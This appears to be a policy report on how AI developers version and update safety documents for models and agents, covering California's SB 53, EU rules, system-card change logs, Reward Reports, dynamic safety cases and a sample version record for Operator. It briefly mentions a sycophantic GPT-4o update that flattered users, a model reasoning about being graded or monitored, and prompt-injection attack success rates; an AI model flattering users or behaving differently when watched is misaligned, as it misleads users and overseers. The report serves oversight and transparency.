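The framework doesn't seem to explain when OpenAI considers a model "substantially modified" under SB 53, though the law requires large developers to include that explanation in their frameworks. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it may run "light touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed, to help it decide whether a Model Report needs an update. This wording leaves OpenAI free to skip the tests, and the passage gives no score or size of change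 that would require a new report.

Anthropic separates its main risk analysis from individual releases. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. Analysis of a less significant update can wait for the next Risk Report, although Anthropic still publishes system cards with major models.

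One advantage of Anthropic's schedule is that the company promises to track and report noteworthy changes to the safeguards described in its Risk Reports, usually in the next report. A developer following this policy would have to report dropping a safeguard like watch mode if that affected catastrophic risk, whereas a policy that covers only new models would let the developer drop it quietly. The report could come up to six months after the change, and the policy doesn't cover everyday mistakes by agents.

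Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. The company puts its legal commitments in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, where SB 53 requires it to explain what counts as a substantial modification.

Google DeepMind's policy is harder to compare on this point. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the policy requires an internal body to approve a documented safety case before any model is broadly released. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks are acceptable. ConductAtlas's summary doesn't mention any specific kind of update that would reopen the case.

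### Did the move of deep research to GPT-5.2 require a new document?

On February 10, 2026, OpenAI moved deep research to GPT-5.2, which had been in ChatGPT for two months and already had a general system card. SB 53 was in force by then, and OpenAI had signed the EU Code. The RAISE Act had not yet taken effect.

If deep research used the same GPT-5.2 as the rest of ChatGPT, there is a strong case that SB 53 did not require a new report, because the model was neither new nor modified. The law also treats a model as separate from the software around it, since its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "combination with other software".

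Even if a court decided that adding GPT-5.2 to deep research was a new deployment, OpenAI could point out that a developer is allowed to publish its report before deployment, and that it had published the GPT-5.2 card two months earlier. If that card had the required contents, a second one would mostly repeat its results on catastrophic risk.

Someone arguing for a new report could start with the law's broad definition of an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could cover deep research as a whole, including its browser. Replacing the trained model inside that system would then be a very substantial modification. Courts must also interpret the law liberally in light of its purposes, and SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent suggested that a new combination of model and tools can affect catastrophic risk.

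This argument probably fails, because a frontier model must be trained on broad data with a certain amount of computing power. That describes GPT-5.2 but not the browser or the report-writing software. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also separates harm caused by a model from harm caused by other software combined with it.

The answer could be different if OpenAI trained a special version of GPT-5.2 for deep research, as it had done with o3. The dispute would then be about whether that version was "substantially" modified. SB 53's rule for counting computing power refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which suggests that the Legislature regarded extra training as material. But "substantially" has to exclude some changes, or developers would need a new report every time they retrained a chat model to adjust its tone.

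A special version trained to search and combine hundreds of sources seems more substantial than a change of tone. Not publishing a report would be hard to defend if OpenAI had found a clear increase in the model's ability to help with biological weapons, but OpenAI could reasonably call the change minor if tests showed no such increase. OpenAI has not said whether a special version exists, so outsiders can't tell whether there is such a change to assess.

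Leaving the old deep research card online unmarked is unlikely to violate SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The card gives a "Medium" biological rating, while OpenAI treats GPT-5.2 as "High", but the old rating was OpenAI's actual assessment of a different model, and the GPT-5.2 card gives the higher one. The law also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. OpenAI would be in a weaker position if it told a customer today that deep research was rated "Medium".

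The EU rules more strongly support the argument for an update because they cover how a developer uses a model. OpenAI began using GPT-5.2 in a product that could browse for up to half an hour and read from connected apps. If that change materially weakened OpenAI's reasons for accepting the model's risks, the company had to update the Model Report.

An update was probably unnecessary because OpenAI had already tested GPT-5.2 with browsing on and applied the "High" biological rating, and deep research had been public for a year with an older model. But OpenAI should at least have considered whether one was needed. It may have done so and recorded its answer in a document that only the AI Office can see, so the lack of a public addendum doesn't show that it ignored the rule.

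The six-month review would not have helped much. GPT-5.2 had been out for six months on June 11, 2026, one day before OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.5 by then, so GPT-5.2 was probably no longer among the company's most capable models.

Even if one of these laws had required a new report, the report might not have included the missing tests. OpenAI could have reported on weapons, hacking and loss of control without rerunning the original card's privacy and prompt injection tests. The same would be true of a similar model swap in New York in 2027, unless the new office adopts rules that require more.

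SB 53 is more relevant when a model is released under a new name without its own card, as GPT-6.1 Sol appears to have been on September 29, 2026. If the model was above the computing threshold and was either new or substantially modified, OpenAI had to publish a report that day. It may have published one somewhere less obvious, or decided that the model was only a minor revision of GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's governance framework doesn't seem to include criteria for what counts as a minor revision, so readers can't check such a decision against them.

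## Proposals for versioned product documentation

Current laws mostly require documents about models, so a developer that documents each version of a product does so voluntarily. It could borrow from several existing designs by AI researchers, software engineers and medical regulators. The designs differ most in what makes the developer update the document.

| Design | What it records | What forces an update |
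|---|---|---|
| Reward Report | What a system optimizes for, why, and how it behaves after release | A schedule and triggers that the developer chooses |
| Dynamic safety case | The argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim | A measurement that crosses a preset limit |
| Version number | Which version is running | A new release |
| AI bill of materials | The models, data and software in a product | A change to any component |
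| Change control plan for medical software | Planned changes and the tests each must pass | A change outside the plan, which generally needs a new review |

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document that developers would keep revising for as long as a system is in use. The name comes from the reward signal in reinforcement learning, but the proposal also covers systems that don't formally use it. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) argues that any system whose designers keep adjusting it with data from its environment can usefully be treated the same way.

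A Reward Report has six sections: basic details, goals, affected people and institutions, technical implementation, test results, and maintenance. The maintenance section is the main difference from a model card. In it, developers commit to a schedule for revisiting the report, list events that would require an earlier revision, and keep a log of what they changed and why. These events could include a safety measurement outside its agreed range or an audit demanded by a group with the power to do so.

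Gilbert and colleagues considered the simpler solution of publishing a new model card after every update. They rejected it partly because model cards don't record why developers chose a method or what evidence would change their minds. They also pointed out that an API can look the same while the model behind it changes. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year under one name.

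A Reward Report might have helped with the sycophantic update of April 2025. OpenAI would have had to list the new thumbs-up signal among its rewards, along with any known ways a model could exploit the reward. The form also has a place for qualities the developer monitors but doesn't reward. Sycophancy belonged there, but OpenAI had no test for it. A blank entry wouldn't have stopped the release, but it might have led OpenAI to give more weight to the testers who thought the model felt slightly off.

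For example, Gilbert and colleagues prepared a report on BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that learned from users' feedback, after consulting its designers. Their questions, which are also good ones to ask about an agent, included how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the company take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public use.

The weakness is that developers choose their own triggers, much as they decide what "substantially modified" means under California's SB 53. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) suggests making standardized reports part of a certification procedure, which could give outsiders some influence over the triggers. The form also has no obvious place to record that an app and an API run different models.

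### Safety cases with automatic warnings

Engineers in most industries write a safety case before release and rarely revise it, because revision is slow manual work. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes automating part of that work with two methods from self-driving cars. The first is to write the argument in a form that software can check for claims without current evidence. The second is to attach a measurable limit to a claim. When a measurement crosses the limit, the software flags the claim, and people decide what to do.

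A dynamic safety case could have helped with the deep research card, where OpenAI gave small monthly quotas as one reason the product was poorly suited to mass persuasion. It could have flagged that claim the same day OpenAI raised the quotas. Someone at OpenAI could then have confirmed in a few minutes that the new quotas were still too small for a mass campaign, and published a sentence saying so.

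This approach only catches problems that somebody has linked to a claim. It would have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. The developer may also keep the safety case private, which would leave users no better informed than before.

### Version numbers and component lists

Software often has a three-part version number such as 2.4.1. Developers change the first part when other programs may stop working with the new version, the second when they add features, and the third when they make small fixes. This scheme is hard to apply to a model because the developer may not know which kind of change retraining has produced. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which was enough to break software that expected plain code.

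Identifying a model version by date avoids that judgment. The API version of Operator's model was dated March 11, 2025. But OpenAI also offers names that it reassigns from one model to another. According to its API changelog, OpenAI updated "chat-latest" on October 7, 2026, and the name points to the newest model available to most paying ChatGPT users. A safety document that cited "chat-latest" could go out of date when OpenAI changed the model behind the name.

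Test results need version dates as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 resisted 100% of attacks through connected apps, but OpenAI had reported 96.3% for the same model in April. The three older models in the table have the same scores as in April, so the test probably hadn't changed. OpenAI may have updated GPT-5.5 or corrected a mistake. The card's only explanation is a general note that comparison values come from recent snapshots.

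The test can also change. GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted 97.8% of attacks through function calls in March, but 69.7% in the July card, where OpenAI used stronger attacks and combined them with attacks through search. Without a version label on the test, a reader could mistake the lower score for a large decline in the model's resistance.

A bill of materials gives more detail than a version number because it lists every component of a product. Companies already use these lists to find which of their programs contain a faulty component. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. Software can produce a new list with each release, so updates take little work.

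For an agent, the list should include the model, the system prompt, the tools, the monitors, the confirmation policy and the default settings. Each of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 would have appeared as a new version of one component. Anthropic could have published a hash instead of its code or prompt. A hash is a short string computed from a file, which changes when the file changes but doesn't reveal the contents.

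Outsiders can't check such a list against a product that runs on the developer's servers, and the list doesn't show whether a change matters. The list also needs precise entries. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) has a field for "versioned model name(s)". Google filled it in with "The Gemini 3 Pro family of models" and referred readers to the individual model cards for details.

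In 2025, Google introduced Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different companies work together. Each agent has a machine-readable "agent card" that lists its web address, skills and version number. The standard fields don't cover the underlying model or safety tests, but a developer could add links to information about both.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical software that uses AI. A manufacturer may want to retrain a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, but a full review of every new version would be slow. Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new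 application, as long as each version passes the tests in the plan.

OpenAI could have written a plan like this for Operator in January 2025. The plan might have allowed a new model if the product kept the same tools and the new model did at least as well as the old one on confirmations, harmful tasks and prompt injection. The o3 version would have met those conditions. The plan would not have covered ChatGPT agent, because it added a terminal and access to users' apps.

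A plan like this makes the developer choose the passing scores before it knows the results. That would help avoid disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Such a plan also answers the objection that more documentation would delay security fixes. It could permit retraining against new prompt injections at any time, with a short automatic test before release and full results within 30 days. OpenAI could then have shipped its December 2025 security update to Atlas just as quickly. The plan should also allow even faster fixes outside the model, since delaying them would benefit nobody. In the ChatGPT agent card, for example, OpenAI says it can rapidly update the agent's monitors when it learns of new attacks.

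The comparison with medicine has limits. A program that reads brain scans has one job, so the FDA can judge whether a change affects that job, but people use agents for almost anything. No US agency has a similar role for agents. A developer could publish a plan voluntarily, but it could also rewrite the plan after failing one of its own tests. Dated copies would at least let readers see the change.

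### OpenAI's two safety sites

OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) on May 14, 2025, nine days before it changed Operator's model. The page let readers compare models on disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, and whether they followed OpenAI's instructions over those of developers and users. OpenAI promised to update it "periodically". According to a news report, *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking*, updates were expected to coincide with major model updates.

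The hub was useful for chat models but of little use for agents. It covered only text, measured hallucinations without web browsing, and did not test confirmations or attacks hidden in web pages. For jailbreaks it used goodness@0.1, the stricter metric from the January Operator card. If OpenAI had used the same metric in the Operator addendum nine days later, readers could have compared the new model's score directly with the old one's 0.66.

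The page had a single "last updated" date and no list of earlier versions, so readers couldn't tell from it how often OpenAI had changed the results. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) still listed the hub among OpenAI's transparency measures.

OpenAI's later Deployment Safety site is organized by document. In late November 2026, its front page listed eight updates, including three for October versions of GPT-6 models. One of the three, the addendum for GPT-6 Luna's October 29 update, probably covers the version of GPT-6 that flatters users less, whose release note had no safety figures. None of the eight titles mentions ChatGPT Work, deep research or Codex.

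Old documents have generally remained available. According to ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI shortened the list of system cards on its safety page on September 5, 2026, but readers could still reach the rest through a "Load more" button.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is the closest thing to a version record on the newer site. It distinguishes the July and August models by product and identifies the model that the August ones replaced as the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. The release note for that June update had no safety results, so the comparison in the August card gave readers some evidence about the update's safety six weeks late.

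In the August card, OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI said that a trial with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses and that it would investigate the difference between the two results. Release notes tend to omit this kind of information, even though two sentences are enough to tell a user.

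### What the change logs record

Some of the changes in the GPT-6 Astra card's log are substantial. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI rewrote the section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored, and removed a chart "to reduce confusion". The log records the removal, but readers need a copy of the original card to judge whether the chart was confusing.

Dated copies preserve earlier versions of a safety document after it is revised. OpenAI's web version of the GPT-5.6 card includes a passage marked as added on August 3, 2026, while OpenAI's PDF of the same card is dated July 9 and preserves the launch version. Developers could easily keep a PDF of every later revision as well.

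Anthropic puts change logs at the front of its system cards. The log in the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has two entries. In July 2025, Anthropic added a footnote and fixed some formatting. On September 2, it corrected the results of a test that gave the models impossible coding tasks. It had already published the correct numbers on August 5 in the card for Claude Opus 4.1, so the two cards gave different results for four weeks. Anthropic also kept the original file online at its own address, which is useful to historians, but that file has no warning about the incorrect results.

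Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a better example of an update prompted by a product change. Fable 5, the generally available version of the model, has extra safeguards, including one against helping rival developers build frontier models. Two days after the launch, Anthropic changed that safeguard to hand requests over to an Opus model. It updated the card the same day, listed the affected sections, and kept a labeled account of the first version where it was still relevant. The change involved no new model, the same situation in which Codex's documentation fell behind.

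Two weeks later, Anthropic corrected the card's summary, which had described the alignment risk as "low" when the full analysis called it "very low". The mistake made the model look slightly riskier, so it probably did no harm. But many people read only the summary, and without the log they could not have known the rating had changed.

Google's approach makes changes harder to follow. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists models back to Gemini 1.0, but it gives at most one date for each card, either its publication or its latest update. When Google released a second version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it revised the existing card. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* explains in a footnote that the model previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". Google gave the newer model the "Preview" name with a different date, so anyone who had cited the old name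 was now citing the wrong model.

Some of Google's cards also depend on earlier ones. For more about known limitations, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers readers to the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, which refers them to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card. The 3.8 card's passage on acceptable use still names the 3.7 model, apparently because someone copied it without changing the name.

In 2025, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Reporting once per family saves work, but an AI governance expert objected that a version adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model. The objection also applies to agents, because developers often train a special version of a model for browsing or computer use.

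### Too many pages to read

More documents could make the problem worse, because people already struggle to read the existing ones. The Fable 5 card has more than 300 pages, and Mowshowitz headed part of his review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, "Another Week Another Giant System Card". The next version's card had more than 200 pages, and he wrote in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that he would concentrate on what had changed. If such a dedicated reader of system cards focuses on the changes, developers should probably identify them for everyone else.

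A smaller change can have a shorter document. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for example, is an addendum of just over 20 pages to a card of more than 120. But short addenda can create a long series of separate documents like Google's, so each product also needs one current page that links to all of them.

Automatic comparison is a poor substitute for a log written by the developer, because only the developer can say which edits users should care about. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) counts 251 modified sentences in a single revision, but many of the changes were to spacing, punctuation and page layout. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI — OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) withdraws a reported change because the two copies had the same text. The comparison had treated features of the web page, such as its navigation, as part of the card.

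### A version record for Operator

A useful record can fit on one page. The example below covers Operator's move from GPT-4o to o3, and almost everything in it comes from documents OpenAI published.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of change | May 23, 2025 |
| Model in the app | A version of o3 trained for computer use. OpenAI published no version date. |
| Model in the API | No change: a GPT-4o model, version of March 11, 2025 |
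| Tools | No change: a browser, without direct access to a terminal |
| Tests rerun | Harmful tasks, excessive refusals, confirmations, prompt injection |
| Lower scores | Threatening harassment, sexual exploitation, sexual content involving minors |
| Results without a comparison | Personal data: OpenAI had redefined the categories, and could no longer run one newer test on the old model |
| No new result, with a reason | Injection monitor: no change to the monitor |
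| No new result, no reason given | Mistakes on everyday tasks, refusal of high-risk tasks, the harder set of disallowed requests |
| Dangerous-capability ratings | Taken from o3, because the new version had little extra training and no terminal |
| Safeguards still in place | Confirmations, watch mode, refusal of high-risk tasks, injection monitor |
| Earlier document | App: the January 2025 card's test results no longer apply, but its description of the safeguards does. API: the whole card still applies. |

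The row for lower scores would have been particularly useful. In the addendum, OpenAI wrote that its updated metrics for product-specific risks "match or exceed" those of the old model. That was accurate for the tests it described, but the three lower scores were in a different table, where a hurried reader could easily have missed them.

The last row would have solved most of the problem with the January card. OpenAI could have put a copy of the record at the top of that card and left the original text below it, so that readers knew which parts to trust for each version of Operator.

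This record would give an attacker little help. It names the kinds of tests but not the attacks, and someone who learns that 20% of injections succeed still has to find one that works. Disclosing a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed yet could help an attacker more, so a version record can leave that entry blank and give a date by which the developer will fill it in.

### When a short record is enough

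Running every test after every change would be expensive, but the sycophantic GPT-4o update is a good reason not to let developers skip them all whenever they guess that a change is small. A better approach is to run a small set of automatic tests after every change to the model, its instructions or its safeguards, and the full set if a score falls too far.

OpenAI already reruns old work with new models on a large scale. For the GPT-5.6 card, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and used software to label disallowed content. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from about 0.05% of answers with GPT-5.5 to about 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found about half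 as many flags for serious misbehavior as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

So computing power is probably not the main obstacle, at least for the largest developers. People still have to check the results and write the record. Running the old and new versions together at the time of the change also takes fewer resources than returning to the old one later.

The tests need to be large enough to work as a trigger. Suppose OpenAI wanted to notice if Operator's confirmation rate fell from 92% to 87%. With 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the formula used earlier gives the number of tasks for each version:

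n = 7.84 × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.87 × 0.13) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 585

OpenAI's confirmation test had 607 tasks, so it was already about the right size.

False alarms add up across several tests. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would give a false alarm after about 40% of harmless updates. The developer could reduce that figure to about 2.5% by repeating any failed test with new tasks before starting a full round. But a real fall of five points would then have to show up twice, and the chance of catching it would drop from 80% to 64%. For a test of whether an agent asks before spending money, accepting the extra false alarms would be better.

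Some changes should lead to a full round of tests, whatever the agent scores on the existing ones. If a developer gives an agent a terminal, access to email or permission to work unattended, the agent may pass all the old tests because they don't cover the new ability.
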